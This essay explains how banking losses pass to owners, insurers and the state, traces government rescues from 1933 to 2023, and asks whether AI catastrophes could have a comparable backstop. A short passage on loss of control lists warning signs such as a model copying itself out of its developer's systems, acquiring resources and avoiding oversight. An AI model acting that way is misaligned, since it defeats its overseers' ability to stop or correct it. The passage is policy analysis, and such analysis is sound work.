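# The state as loss absorber of last resort, and whether AI catastrophes can have one

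## What is a loss absorber of last resort, and why does AI raise the question?

Bank regulators write their rules expecting that some banks will still fail. When a failure threatens the rest of the financial system, a government or central bank can lend, guarantee or pay. One objection to applying the methods of banking supervision to artificial intelligence is therefore that banking rules work because a state stands behind them, and no state stands behind AI in the same way. Either the claim about finance or the claim about AI could be wrong.

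A loss absorber of last resort, usually the state, bears the losses that remain after owners, creditors, insurers and the rest of an industry have paid all they can. A backstop is a standing promise or power to cover those losses. A government can be the loss absorber of last resort without having set up a backstop, because it may still end up paying after a disaster.

### How losses pass through a bank

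A bank takes deposits, which customers can mostly withdraw at any time, and lends the money out for years. A small bank might have assets of 100, deposits of 92 and capital of 8. Capital is the owners' money, the difference between what the bank owns and what it owes. It is a source of funding that the bank lends out along with the deposits, and Farag, Harland and Nixon warn in *Bank capital and liquidity*, a Bank of England primer, against picturing it as cash "set aside". Capital works as a buffer because the bank has no duty to repay its owners, so a loss reduces their stake before anyone else loses money.

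A bank covers the losses it expects through the interest it charges, and it holds capital to absorb any losses beyond those. In the primer's example, a lender that makes 100 loans of £1 and expects five to go bad breaks even by charging a little over 5 percent interest.

Who loses after the owners depends on which deposits are insured. In the United States, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a government corporation, generally insures deposits up to $250,000 per customer at each bank. Suppose 69 of the 92 are within the limit and 23 are above it.

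Now borrowers default and the bank loses 5. Its assets fall to 95, it still owes 92, and its capital drops to 3. The owners have lost more than half their stake, and nobody else has lost anything. The bank stays open, but its capital is now only about 3.2 percent of assets. US law generally requires the authorities to close a bank within 90 days once that figure falls to 2 percent.

With a loss of 10, the assets are worth 90 against deposits of 92. The owners have nothing left, and the bank is insolvent, meaning that its debts exceed its assets, in this case by 2. The law sets the order of repayment. According to the FDIC's *Depository Institution Resolutions Handbook*, depositors come before general creditors, followed by subordinated creditors (lenders who agreed to wait) and then shareholders. Each class must be paid in full before the next receives anything. Had the bank raised 5 of its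 92 by selling bonds, the bondholders would have lost the whole 2. This bank has no bondholders, so the shortfall falls on the deposits. The FDIC pays the insured depositors or, more often, moves their accounts to a healthy bank, and takes over their claims on the failed one. It then shares the loss with the uninsured depositors in proportion to their claims. Insured deposits make up 69 of the 92, or three quarters, so the deposit insurance fund loses 1.5 and the uninsured depositors lose 0.5.

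A loss of 40 leaves assets of 60. The owners' 8 absorbs part of the loss, and the remaining 32 is split in the same proportions as before, with 8 falling on the uninsured depositors and 24 on the fund. The fund can cover even this if only one small bank is in trouble. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Deposit Insurance for Banks and Credit Unions* explains that the money comes from premiums paid by all insured banks, not from taxes. The fund held $150.1 billion in the third quarter of 2025, according to the FDIC.

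The state becomes involved when many banks lose money at once. That $150.1 billion was 1.40 percent of insured deposits. By the second quarter of 2026 the ratio had risen to 1.48 percent, according to an FDIC release reposted by Compliance Alliance, a compliance service for banks. If the example bank represents the entire banking system, the fund holds only about 1 against insured deposits of 69, and the losses fall as follows.

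| Loss | Owners | Uninsured depositors | Deposit insurance fund | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 8 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 40 | 8 | 8 | 1 | 23 |

The FDIC can borrow up to $100 billion from the US Treasury. In the example's units, that is a little over 0.6, enough to cover the 0.5 in the middle row but far short of 23. A loss of 23 would be a third of all insured deposits, or roughly $3.6 trillion on the 2025 figures, and no fund or credit line of that size exists. The deposits would then be backed by the "full faith and credit" of the United States, in the words of an older Congressional Research Service report. Congress would have to find the money or let insured savers go unpaid.

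### Short of cash and short of assets

The same bank can get into trouble even if all its loans are good. Suppose it holds 10 in cash and 90 in long-term loans, and depositors ask for 15. The bank is illiquid, meaning short of cash, though its assets still exceed its debts. It can raise cash by selling loans, but buyers in a panic pay less than the loans are worth. If the run continues until the bank has sold all 90 at a tenth below their value, it loses 9, which is more than its capital, so the cash shortage has made it insolvent.

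A lender of last resort, normally a central bank, exists to break that sequence. It lends to institutions that nobody else will fund during a panic, usually against security, and is repaid when the panic has passed. If the bank was sound, nobody has to lose money. Lending does much less for a bank with assets of 60 and debts of 92, which needs someone to cover the shortfall of 32 rather than lend it more. Mehta (2026) writes in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* that AI has no lender-of-last-resort backstop. This raises the wider question of whether AI catastrophes can have a loss absorber of last resort, which would also have to deal with losses that lending cannot fix.

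### Three meanings of "absorbing" a loss

People who say that a state can absorb a loss may mean three different things.

The state may bear the loss permanently. If the Treasury paid the 23 in the last row of the table without charging the surviving banks, present or future taxpayers would be poorer by 23. The loss would still exist, but it would be spread over many more people.

Or the state may pay first and recover the money later. US law treats the FDIC's credit line this way. The U.S. Code's *Borrowing authority* section bars the Treasury from advancing anything until it and the FDIC have agreed a repayment schedule, and the agreement has to show that the charges on banks will cover the debt and interest. The 0.5 in the middle row is therefore an advance. Banks repay it over the following years, and their owners and customers bear the cost. The state has given the industry time to pay,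 which helps only if there is still an industry to charge when repayment is due.

Finally, the state may prevent the loss by making a promise. The bank lost 9 in its fire sale because depositors ran, fearing they would be too late if they waited. A guarantee, which is a promise to pay someone else's debt if they do not, removes the reason to hurry. Depositors stay, the bank keeps its loans, and the guarantor may never pay anything. The Congressional Research Service lists maintaining public confidence as a purpose of deposit insurance, which fits this reading. A guarantee prevents losses that depend on what people believe will happen next, but it cannot bring back money that a bankrupt borrower has already lost.

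In practice the three overlap. A bailout spends public money, or puts it at risk, to keep a failing firm or its creditors from bearing a loss. It may start as a guarantee, become a loan and end as a cost to taxpayers. Governments did all of these between 1933 and 2023.

### What the promise does to behavior

The expectation of public support encourages risk-taking even in years when nobody draws on that support. Farag and colleagues explain that banks provide services an economy cannot do without, so the authorities will step in during a crisis. Banks that expect this take more risk and fund themselves with less capital. Depositors and investors expect it too, so they watch their banks less closely and lend to them more cheaply, which encourages still more risk. Economists call this moral hazard, which means taking more risk because someone else will bear part of the loss. Charity hazard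 is a similar problem, in which people take too little care, or buy too little insurance, because they expect public relief after a disaster.

The usual answer is prudential regulation, the rules and supervision meant to keep financial firms, and the system they form, able to survive losses. Capital requirements are the best-known part. On this account, the rules and the state's promise depend on each other. The rules limit what the promise will cost, and the promise lets supervisors tolerate rules that sometimes fail. Britain's bank supervisor, the Prudential Regulation Authority, does not try to prevent every bank failure, as Farag and colleagues note. It tries to ensure that banks can fail without cutting off the services their customers need.

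### The AI losses in question

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, as opposed to narrow systems that do one job, such as processing insurance claims. A frontier AI developer is a company that trains them. A legal definition has to be more precise. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, would for now count any organization with a model trained on 10²⁶ or more arithmetic operations. Only a handful of models on the market had crossed that threshold by July 2026. Thomas concedes that it measures the scale of training, not what a model can do. Other proposals are based on a company's finances, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, argued for regulating large developers rather than particular models or uses. The developer is the natural place to start when asking who pays, because its owners are in the same position as a bank's shareholders.

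Loss of control means AI systems acting against their operators' intentions in ways that people cannot stop or reverse. A costly malfunction that ends when an engineer switches the system off does not qualify. Mehta lists warning signs that developers should have to report: a model copying itself out of its developer's systems, acquiring resources, or avoiding oversight. The damage from loss of control has no fixed limit, unlike the losses of a bank's creditors, who can lose no more than they lent. It may still be growing while someone tries to add it up.

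Mass-casualty misuse means using AI to kill or injure people on a large scale, for example with a biological weapon or an attack on infrastructure. The system can contribute to this harm without malfunctioning, simply by doing what its user asks. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards and advanced cyberattacks on critical infrastructure among the catastrophic risks that the leading AI companies consider most salient. The attacker is the obvious person to blame but seldom has the means to compensate the victims.

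Either kind of event could produce claims larger than any company's assets. Lawyers and economists call a party judgment-proof if it cannot pay the damages a court could order and so is not deterred by them. A firm has no more to lose from causing harm of 100 times its value than from causing harm equal to its value. One possible remedy is an indemnity, in which the government agrees to cover a company's liability and can charge a fee and set conditions.

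*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) argues that a government is exposed to the risk of a major disaster even without a formal agreement to cover it, because it cannot credibly commit to refusing relief to the victims. The state would therefore already be a loss absorber for AI, but without premiums, limits or a plan. In a footnote, Trout makes an exception for existential risks, meaning threats to the survival of humanity, because governments, too, are judgment-proof against those.

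Deaths raise a further difficulty because the bank's ledger doesn't record them. Regulators weigh deaths against costs using the value of a statistical life, which is about $10 million in the United States. The figure reflects what people would pay for small changes in risk, not what they would accept in exchange for certain death. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

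### Why the question is live

In 2026 the idea of overseeing AI companies like financial firms moved from policy papers into government. In April, Thomas proposed a body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organization that regulates US securities brokers under Securities and Exchange Commission supervision. Google took up the structure in June, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for something similar in July. That month, Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop such a plan and that the White House was reviewing it. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*, used the history of finance to argue that such industry bodies cannot replace public oversight.

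FINRA oversees brokers, not banks. Mehta's plan is closer to bank regulation. It adapts six mechanisms, including buffers that grow with risk, from Basel III, the international bank capital standards that followed the 2008 crisis. Neither Thomas nor Mehta proposes an equivalent of the deposit insurance fund or the Treasury's credit line.

Whether governments should rescue AI companies from their own financial troubles is a separate dispute. In *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, a report for the Open Markets Institute, Sherer urges policymakers to prepare to resist demands for a bailout if the AI market collapses. The first to lose money in such a collapse would be investors, who chose the risk and hoped to profit from it. Loss of control over AI, or its misuse to cause mass casualties, would also injure people who had never invested in an AI company or used its models.

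## How did governments end financial crises from 1933 to 2023?

The American backstop for banks took its modern form in 1933, after three years of the authorities letting thousands of banks close. Over the next ninety years governments lent to banks in trouble, guaranteed their debts, bought their shares and took over their bad loans. They usually stopped a run within days or weeks, but repairing the banks took much longer, and depositors, shareholders and workers still bore many of the losses.

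### The bank holiday of 1933

*Banking Crises in Historical Perspective* (Frydman and Xu, 2023) reports that close to 10,000 American banks, about 40 percent of the total, suspended operations between 1929 and 1933. The final wave began in Michigan on February 14, 1933, when the governor closed every bank in the state because one Detroit bank, Union Guardian Trust, was about to fail. *Why Did FDR's Bank Holiday Succeed?* (Silber, 2009) describes how the closure frightened depositors across the country. Cash held by the public rose from $5.47 billion on February 8 to $7.25 billion on March 8. By the time Franklin Roosevelt became president on March 4, every state had closed banks or limited withdrawals.

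Congress had created the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, to prevent crises like this. But the law required it to hold gold worth at least 40 percent of the notes it issued, and by March 3 the ratio at the New York Reserve Bank had fallen to 24 percent. Its governor refused to take responsibility for operating below the minimum, even after the Federal Reserve Board suspended the rule.

Roosevelt shut all the country's banks from March 6, 1933. Three days later Congress passed the Emergency Banking Act, which gave the Federal Reserve new powers to issue emergency currency. On March 12 Roosevelt told radio listeners that only sound banks would reopen and that their money would be safer in a reopened bank than under a mattress. The first banks opened the next day, and depositors lined up to put cash back in. By the end of the month they had returned two-thirds of what they had withdrawn.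 When the stock exchange reopened on March 15, the Dow Jones index rose 15.34 percent.

Historians disagree about why the bank holiday of March 1933 worked. Some credit Roosevelt's speech. Silber credits the Federal Reserve's commitment to supply reopened banks with unlimited currency, which amounted to a guarantee of every deposit in them. On this view, depositors had little need to trust the inspections, which could not have covered thousands of banks in a week. Temin and Wigmore, whom Silber disputes, trace the recovery to Roosevelt's later decision to let the dollar fall. The timing favors Silber's explanation of how the run ended, since most of the cash came back in March, before that decision. But it doesn't show whether the guarantee or the speech brought the cash back, because depositors learned of both in the same few days.

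The banks still had to be made solvent after the run stopped, and that job fell largely to the Reconstruction Finance Corporation (RFC), a federal lending agency. The new law allowed it to buy preferred stock, which pays a fixed dividend before ordinary shareholders receive anything. At its peak, the RFC held $1.17 billion of stock in 7,389 banks, according to the New Bagehot Project's *Broad-Based Capital Injections*. It owned stock in half the country's banks and supplied a third of all bank capital. In return, it restricted executives' pay and dividends on common stock, and required banks to set money aside to buy back its shares. The magazine *Financial History* (2022) gives slightly different totals of more than $1.3 billion and 6,800 banks by mid-1935.

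Most of this capital arrived after the panic. The Reconstruction Finance Corporation (1933) reported that by September 30 of that year it had agreed to buy preferred stock in only 112 banks, for $54 million. Financial History counts more than 4,000 bank failures in the nine months after the bank holiday, and only 61 banks closed in 1934. By then the RFC was supporting more than 6,500 institutions, many of the weakest banks were gone, and federal deposit insurance had started on January 1. Any of these could explain part of the drop in failures.

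The new insurance covered only the first $2,500 of each account, far less than Roosevelt had implied in March. Large depositors therefore still had a reason to run, though small savers no longer did. Owners and depositors of the banks that failed in 1933 had already taken their losses.

### Continental Illinois and the savings and loans

Large depositors caused the next major bank run. Continental Illinois, a Chicago bank with about $40 billion in assets, had bought bad oil and gas loans and financed itself with large deposits from other banks and from abroad. Deposit insurance covered only about a tenth of its deposits. In May 1984 uninsured depositors began withdrawing their money, many by wire transfer.

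The FDIC promised to protect all of Continental's depositors and general creditors, whatever the size of their claims. Together with a group of commercial banks, it put in $2 billion of temporary capital, and the Federal Reserve promised to lend whatever cash the bank needed. Carlson and Rose later found that the run slowed but did not stop. Institutions with a lot of money in Continental kept withdrawing it because they gained little by staying with a bank whose future was uncertain. In the summer, the FDIC took over several billion dollars of bad loans and 80 percent of the ownership. Shareholders lost nearly everything, but depositors lost nothing. The FDIC eventually lost about $1.1 billion, which it paid from its insurance fund.

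The savings and loan associations failed more slowly. These lenders, also called thrifts, took short-term deposits and made fixed-rate mortgages lasting up to thirty years. When interest rates rose steeply around 1980, they had to pay depositors more than their old mortgages earned. Many became insolvent, but regulators kept them open, and some made risky property loans, hoping to recover. Insured savers had no reason to withdraw their money, so nothing forced the authorities to act.

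Thrifts had their own federal insurer, and by the late 1980s it was insolvent too. In 1989 Congress abolished it and set up the Resolution Trust Corporation to close failed thrifts, pay their depositors and sell their assets. The clean-up cost about $153 billion, of which taxpayers paid roughly $124 billion and the industry paid most of the rest. This is an actual example of the bottom row in the earlier table.

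Laeven and Valencia (2026), in *Systemic Banking Crises Database*, date a US banking crisis to 1988 and put its fiscal cost at 3.7 percent of GDP. Taxpayers bore that cost, while most savers hardly noticed the crisis. Laeven and Valencia class it as borderline and record no loss of output.

### 2008: lending, guarantees and capital together

By 2008 much of American banking took place outside insured banks. Investment banks borrowed overnight against mortgage securities, and savers kept trillions of dollars in money market funds, which buy short-term debt and try to keep their share price at one dollar. When house prices fell, lenders could not tell which borrowers held the bad mortgages, so they lent less to all of them. The investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt on September 15, and its creditors took large losses.

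The insurer American International Group (AIG) ran short of cash the next day. It had sold protection against losses on mortgage securities, and as the securities fell in price, its customers were entitled to demand collateral. The Federal Reserve agreed to lend it up to $85 billion and took a claim to 79.9 percent of the company. Public commitments to AIG later reached about $182 billion. The banks on the other side of its contracts were paid in full, while its shareholders kept only a small share of the company. By the end of 2012 the government had recovered all its money, plus about $23 billion.

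Also on September 16, the share price of a money market fund that held Lehman debt fell below a dollar, and investors rushed to withdraw from similar funds. The Treasury responded by guaranteeing existing shares in participating funds. It backed the guarantee with a $50 billion fund set up for currency dealings, while the money market fund industry held more than $3 trillion. Withdrawals subsided, and the Treasury collected about $1.2 billion in fees without ever paying a claim.

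Banks still could not borrow from one another for more than a few days. On October 14, 2008, the FDIC offered to guarantee their newly issued senior debt and to insure non-interest-bearing business accounts without limit. At the peak it guaranteed about $346 billion of bank debt. It collected more than $10 billion in fees for the debt guarantees, many times what it lost on them.

The same day, the Treasury announced that it would buy shares in banks with money from the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP). Congress had authorized $700 billion for the program earlier that month, originally to buy mortgage assets. The Treasury eventually spent about $443 billion. It put $245 billion into banks and got back roughly $30 billion more than it put in. The program as a whole lost about $31 billion, largely because it lost money on the carmakers and gave mortgage relief that was never meant to be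 repaid.

Laeven and Valencia's estimate of the crisis's fiscal cost, 4.5 percent of GDP, seems high given these recoveries, mostly because it counts gross outlays. They do this because recoveries can take years to arrive, and they exclude guarantees that governments never had to honor. Gross outlays measure how much money a state had to find during the emergency, while net cost measures what it had lost by the end. Neither measures the risk the state took. If AIG's assets had kept losing value, the government would have owned most of an insolvent company.

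Nobody can say which measure stopped the panic, because the debt guarantee and the share purchases came on the same day, while the Federal Reserve's balance sheet was more than doubling between September and December 2008. Lending alone had not been enough to stop it during the previous year.

### 2020: facilities that hardly anyone used

In March 2020 the pandemic shut down much of the economy, and investors tried to sell almost everything for cash, including US government bonds. Banks were in much better condition than in 2008, but companies and cities suddenly struggled to borrow in the bond markets.

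The Federal Reserve bought vast amounts of government bonds and revived several of its 2008 lending programs. It went beyond those programs by offering to buy the bonds of ordinary companies and to lend to cities and medium-sized businesses. Congress gave the Treasury $454 billion to absorb the first losses on such programs.

In 2020, the Federal Reserve offered far more than it lent. It announced up to $750 billion for corporate bonds and bought about $14 billion. It also offered up to $500 billion to states and cities, but only Illinois and New York's transit authority borrowed any of it. Companies were already selling bonds again in late March, weeks before the Fed bought its first one. Investors had responded to the prospect of a buyer, much as depositors respond to a guarantee.

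The public cost of 2020 came instead from payments to households, forgivable loans to businesses and unemployment benefits, which replaced income that people had lost. Few banks failed, which Laeven and Valencia credit to both the policy response and the larger capital buffers that regulators had required since 2008. Their data cannot separate the two effects.

### March 2023: two rescues in ten days

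Silicon Valley Bank had taken large deposits from technology companies and invested much of the money in long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. About 90 percent of its deposits were uninsured. On March 9, 2023, customers withdrew $42 billion, nearly a quarter of its deposits. Depositors at Signature Bank in New York withdrew more than $10 billion, about a fifth of its deposits, over the following two days.

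In March 2023, regulators closed Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank. On Sunday, March 12, the Treasury secretary invoked the systemic risk exception, a legal power that lets the FDIC protect uninsured depositors when their losses might endanger the financial system. Depositors at both banks could withdraw all their money on Monday, but shareholders got no protection. The Federal Reserve also opened a new facility that lent to other banks on generous terms. Laeven and Valencia estimate that liquidity support peaked at about 1 percent of US bank liabilities.

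A third bank, First Republic, received help from eleven large banks on March 16. Its depositors kept leaving, and on May 1 the authorities closed it and sold almost all of it to JPMorgan Chase. The three failed banks had held $367 billion in deposits, or 2 percent of the US total.

The law requires the FDIC to recover the cost of a systemic risk exception from the banking industry. The FDIC based each banking group's charge on its uninsured deposits at the end of 2022, excluding the first $5 billion, which exempted nearly all small banks. The FDIC's *Special Assessment Collection* (2025) reports that 110 banking organizations were still paying in September 2025, in a system with 4,388 insured institutions.

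The rate was set at 3.36 basis points a quarter, or $336 for each $1 million, for eight quarters. A group with $25 billion in uninsured deposits would pay on $20 billion of them, or $6.7 million a quarter. As the FDIC sold the failed banks' assets, its estimate of the cost rose from $16.3 billion in its 2023 rule to $19.2 billion in March 2024, then fell to $16.7 billion by September 2025. To avoid collecting too much, the FDIC cut the last quarter's rate to 2.97 basis points, so this group would pay about $53 million in all.

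The state covered the loss at first, but the surviving banks have paid for it. Part of their bill depended on a lawsuit in which the successor to Silicon Valley Bank's parent company claimed that the FDIC owed it $1.71 billion in deposits. The $16.7 billion estimate assumed that the successor would win. A federal judge rejected the claim in August 2026 because the bank's former executives had been negligent in the risks they took, according to PYMNTS's *Judge Blocks SVB Parent From Shifting $1.71 Billion Loss to FDIC*. If that ruling becomes final and the FDIC turns out to have collected too much, the banks will receive credits against their ordinary insurance premiums.

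Credit Suisse held 14.2 percent of Swiss banking assets and had been losing customers for months. On March 15, 2023, its largest shareholder said it would put in no more capital, and the share price fell by almost 25 percent. The Swiss National Bank lent 168 billion francs, about a fifth of the country's annual output. Over the weekend the authorities arranged a sale to its rival UBS, with a state guarantee of up to 9 billion francs against losses on the bank's assets. UBS gave up the guarantee that August without having used it.

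Credit Suisse's depositors lost nothing, and its shareholders received about 3 billion francs in UBS stock, less than half the market value of their shares on the last trading day before the takeover. The Swiss financial supervisor wiped out about 16 billion francs of the bank's bonds that were designed to take losses in a crisis. In October 2025 a Swiss court found that write-off unlawful, and the supervisor appealed.

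### What two databases record

These are famous cases from two rich countries. Laeven and Valencia, economists at the European Central Bank and the International Monetary Fund, count 164 banking crises worldwide from 1970 to 2025, including borderline ones. They searched IMF country reports for about 250 terms that suggest banking trouble, then checked the candidates by hand. For each crisis, they record dates, government measures and costs where the data exist.

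Fiscal cost is the public money spent on repairing banks. Output loss is the total gap between actual GDP and its earlier trend over four years, as a share of one year's trend GDP. If output ran 7.5 percent below trend for four years, the loss would be 30 percent.

| Crisis | Fiscal cost (% of GDP) | Output loss (% of GDP) |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 1988 (borderline) | 3.7 | 0 |
| United States, 2007 | 4.5 | 30.0 |
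| Median, high-income countries | 6.7 | 31.8 |
| Median, low- and middle-income countries | 7.5 | 10.8 |

Fiscal costs varied widely around the medians. Sweden spent 0.2 percent of GDP in 2008, Ireland and Iceland 37.6 percent each, and Indonesia 56.8 percent after 1997. Estimates of output losses are less certain than those of fiscal costs because they depend on the choice of trend and include the effects of other shocks in the same years, such as a fall in oil prices.

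Central banks lent to banks in nearly every crisis. In the median crisis, this lending peaked at 20 percent of the banking system's deposits and foreign liabilities. Laeven and Valencia also list the other measures used in 81 episodes, and a tally of their entries gives these frequencies.

| Measure | Episodes out of 81 |
|---|---|
| New capital for banks | 60 |
| Nationalization of important banks | 42 |
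| Broad guarantees of bank debts | 36 |
| Purchases of bank assets | 35 |
| Freezes on deposits | 10 |
| Bank holidays | 8 |

Bank holidays like Roosevelt's in 1933 have become rare, and most governments that have declared one recently, including those of Cyprus and Lebanon, had few alternatives. Rich countries use guarantees more often than poor ones, perhaps because depositors trust their promises more.

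*Banking-Crisis Interventions Across Time and Space* (Metrick and Schmelzing, 2021) catalogues government interventions rather than crises. It lists 1,946 of them in 143 countries, from a Roman cash disbursement in the year 33 to 2019. Lending accounts for 28.9 percent, followed by guarantees (16.3 percent), capital injections (14.8 percent), changes or suspensions of rules (14.4 percent) and the restructuring of failed banks (13.0 percent). Capital injections have been the largest group since 1972. The busiest year was 2008, with 172 interventions, compared with 71 recorded for 1931.

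About 1,180 of these interventions belong to 456 crises that earlier researchers had identified. The remaining 768 took place at other times, and Metrick and Schmelzing group them into 455 "candidate crises". Some of these may be small crises that earlier researchers missed. Others may be crises that governments prevented, which would make them the most useful cases for judging whether rescues work.

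### Did the interventions end the crises?

It is tempting to read all this as proof that financial crises end when the state steps in. Laeven and Valencia's count cannot prove it, because they use the state's response to decide what a crisis is. An episode normally qualifies only if the banking system shows serious distress and the government has taken at least three of six major steps:

- a deposit freeze or bank holiday;
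- significant nationalizations;
- restructuring costs of at least 3 percent of GDP;
- central bank lending of at least 5 percent of deposits and foreign liabilities;
- significant guarantees;
- asset purchases of at least 5 percent of GDP.

An episode can qualify without meeting the second test if its losses are extreme, such as when bad loans exceed a fifth of all lending. Otherwise, the list omits panics that the government ignored and that ended on their own. Because every crisis ends eventually, a list made up mostly of rescues will show crises ending after rescues whether or not the rescues helped.

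The definition also excludes some of the best evidence in the state's favor, because an early rescue can keep a crisis from becoming systemic. Neither rescue of March 2023 counts as a systemic crisis. Swiss central bank lending came to 4.5 percent of the banking system's liabilities, just under the threshold, and neither government spent public money on restructuring. Laeven and Valencia believe early action prevented wider damage in both countries.

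Metrick and Schmelzing's broader sample includes such cases, but its results are also hard to interpret. They compare income per person in the five years after each crisis with its earlier trend. The total shortfall averages 12.7 percent of a year's GDP after the established crises and 4.3 percent after the candidate crises, while ordinary years show a gain of 4.9 percent. The smaller shortfall after candidate crises could mean that the interventions worked or that the trouble was minor from the start. Governments also do more when a crisis is worse, so a simple comparison can make effective measures look harmful. For this reason, Metrick and Schmelzing decline to rank the instruments.

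Better evidence comes from Mississippi, where the border between two Federal Reserve districts runs through the middle of the state and created something close to an experiment. When panic struck in late 1930, the Atlanta Reserve Bank lent freely to troubled banks in the south, while the St. Louis Reserve Bank mostly refused to lend to those in the north. The economies on either side were much alike, yet banks in the north suspended operations at much higher rates. The difference faded after St. Louis adopted Atlanta's policy in July 1931. Richardson and Troost, whose study Frydman and Xu describe, estimate that without Atlanta's help the number of failures would have been about 40 percent higher.

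A second study that Frydman and Xu discuss, by Ferguson and colleagues, covers many countries since the 1870s. It uses central bank governors' beliefs before a crisis to predict how readily they would lend during it. Since those beliefs did not depend on the severity of the crisis, they help separate the effect of lending from the conditions that prompted it. Crises were milder and recoveries quicker where the central bank lent more.

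There is good evidence that early lending limits bank failures and some evidence that it shortens the slump. Private rescuers can also end a panic. In 1907, when the United States had no central bank, the financier J.P. Morgan organized a series of private rescues that were instrumental in ending that year's panic. But private rescues can fail, as when eleven banks tried to save First Republic. Public promises don't always end a run at once either, as the case of Continental shows.

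Laeven and Valencia consider a crisis over once output and bank credit have both begun at least two years of growth. By that measure, about a third of crises lasted five years or more, despite government lending, guarantees and new capital. The American panic of 2008 had eased by the spring of 2009, but they date the end of the crisis to 2011.

### The losses that stayed where they fell

The rescues protected some people far better than others. After 1933 small depositors in the United States lost almost nothing, and from 1984 onward the authorities often protected large depositors too. Shareholders usually lost most or all of their money, though many banks' shareholders kept their shares under TARP. Bondholders' losses were unpredictable. AIG's bondholders were paid in full, but Lehman's, whose company went bankrupt the same week AIG was rescued, lost heavily. Some of Credit Suisse's bondholders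 lost everything even though its shareholders received something.

Workers and businesses outside finance had no claim on any of these programs. American employers cut about 8.7 million jobs between early 2008 and early 2010, and millions of families lost their homes. The government spent 4.5 percent of GDP on the banks, before recoveries, while the output loss was 30 percent. Even if the banking crisis caused only half of that loss, it did more than three times as much damage to the wider economy as the government spent on the banks. Unemployment benefits and lower tax bills shifted some of the loss to the government, but the people who had lost wages, profits or houses bore most of it.

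## Why can a state absorb losses that banks cannot?

A government can deal with financial losses in five ways that a private bank cannot, or can use only on a small scale. It can lend during a panic, guarantee debts, spread a loss over all taxpayers, borrow to put off paying for it, and create money. Lending and guarantees mostly prevent losses, while spreading and borrowing determine who pays for a loss that has already happened, and when. Creating money can do a little of both.

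### Lending in a panic

The classic advice on emergency lending comes from Walter Bagehot's *Lombard Street* (1873). Bagehot, who edited *The Economist*, was writing about the Bank of England, then a private company that held the country's only large store of spare cash. He argued that in a panic the Bank should charge a very high rate of interest and, at that rate, lend as much as anyone with good security asks for.

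The high rate acts as a fine on people who borrow out of needless caution, which saves the reserve for those who need it. Lending freely matters because refusals frighten people. If the Bank turned away a merchant with good security, Bagehot wrote, the news would spread through the market within half an hour. In the panic of 1825, the Bank at first tried to protect its reserve by lending as little as possible, and a minister said the country had come within a day of barter. The Bank then reversed itself and lent in every way it could think of, and Bagehot attributed its success to that change.

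Almost nothing sells at its usual price in a panic, so Bagehot thought the Bank of England should lend against anything that bankers commonly accepted as security in ordinary times. He thought it could safely refuse bad security, because unsound firms were a small minority and kept quiet for fear that someone would notice their weakness. The Bank therefore did not need to make loans that would lose money.

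This is why the rule suits illiquid banks but not insolvent ones. The bank in the earlier example, with 10 in cash and 90 in sound loans, can meet a demand for 15 by borrowing 5 against loans worth far more. When the panic passes, it repays the 5 with interest.

Without deposit insurance, if the bank with assets of 60 and deposits of 92 closed at once, every depositor would get about 65 cents on the dollar. If the central bank instead lent it 32 against its best loans, and the quickest depositors withdrew that money, the bank would still owe 92, with 32 due to the central bank and 60 to the remaining depositors. The central bank could recover its full 32 from the collateral, leaving 28 for the remaining depositors, or about 47 cents on the dollar. The total loss would still be 32, but the slower depositors would bear all of it.

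In practice a lender may not know which kind of bank it is dealing with. A bond whose price has fallen by a third may recover after the panic, or the new price may be right. A central bank that lends against the old value will lose money if the new price is right and the borrower fails.

Hankey, a director of the Bank, called Bagehot's position "the most mischievous doctrine ever broached in the monetary or banking world", because bankers who expected the Bank's help would stop keeping enough cash of their own. Bagehot replied that nobody else had any cash to lend. At the worst point of the 1866 panic, borrowers could not raise even £50,000 of new money elsewhere, whatever security they offered. The Bank could not save itself by refusing to lend, since other banks kept their own reserves on deposit there and would have withdrawn them. Both men could be right, because a central bank that stops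 a panic can also create moral hazard by doing so.

Following Bagehot's rule also required powers that a company could not give itself. *Political Foundations of the Lender of Last Resort* (Calomiris, Flandreau and Laeven, 2016) identifies five preconditions that European states established in the nineteenth century. The central bank's notes had to be legal tender, so people could use them to settle debts. The bank needed a mandate to act in a crisis and the freedom to charge high rates, which usury laws had prevented until several countries lifted their ceilings after the crisis of 1857. Governments taxed its crisis profits, so that high rates looked less like profiteering. The bank also had to grade borrowers before a crisis, which limited favoritism during it.

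Emergency lending on these terms usually made money. The central bank held collateral and charged high rates, and its borrowers wanted to repay so that they could borrow again. A central bank that follows Bagehot's rule therefore absorbs few losses. It prevents the losses that forced sales would cause, but whoever made bad loans still bears the losses on them.

### Why a believed guarantee can cost nothing

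Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig's 1983 model is the standard explanation of how a guarantee stops a bank run. *Banks and Liquidity Creation* (Diamond, 2007) works through the model with small numbers.

One hundred people each put 1 into a bank, which has no capital of its own. The bank buys an asset that pays 1 for each unit sold early and 2 for each unit held until later. Twenty-five depositors will need their money early. Nobody knows in advance who they will be, and the bank cannot check afterwards who really needs the money.

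People who held the asset themselves would get 1 if they needed money early and 2 if they could wait. The bank pays 1.28 early or 1.813 late. The average payout is slightly lower, 1.68 instead of 1.75, but cautious people prefer the bank's terms because they get more when they need money early. The model assumes that an amount c gives a person satisfaction of 1 − 1/c, and 1.28 and 1.813 are the best terms the bank can offer people with those preferences.

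If only the 25 withdraw early, the bank sells 32 of its 100 units to pay them, since 25 × 1.28 = 32. The other 68 units grow to 136, which gives each of the remaining 75 people 1.813. That is more than the 1.28 they would get by withdrawing early, so they wait.

The bank cannot keep the same promise if too many people withdraw early. Each withdrawal forces it to sell assets for half of what they would later pay, which leaves less for those who wait.

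| People who withdraw early | Units the bank must sell | Left for each person who waits |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 32 | 1.813 |
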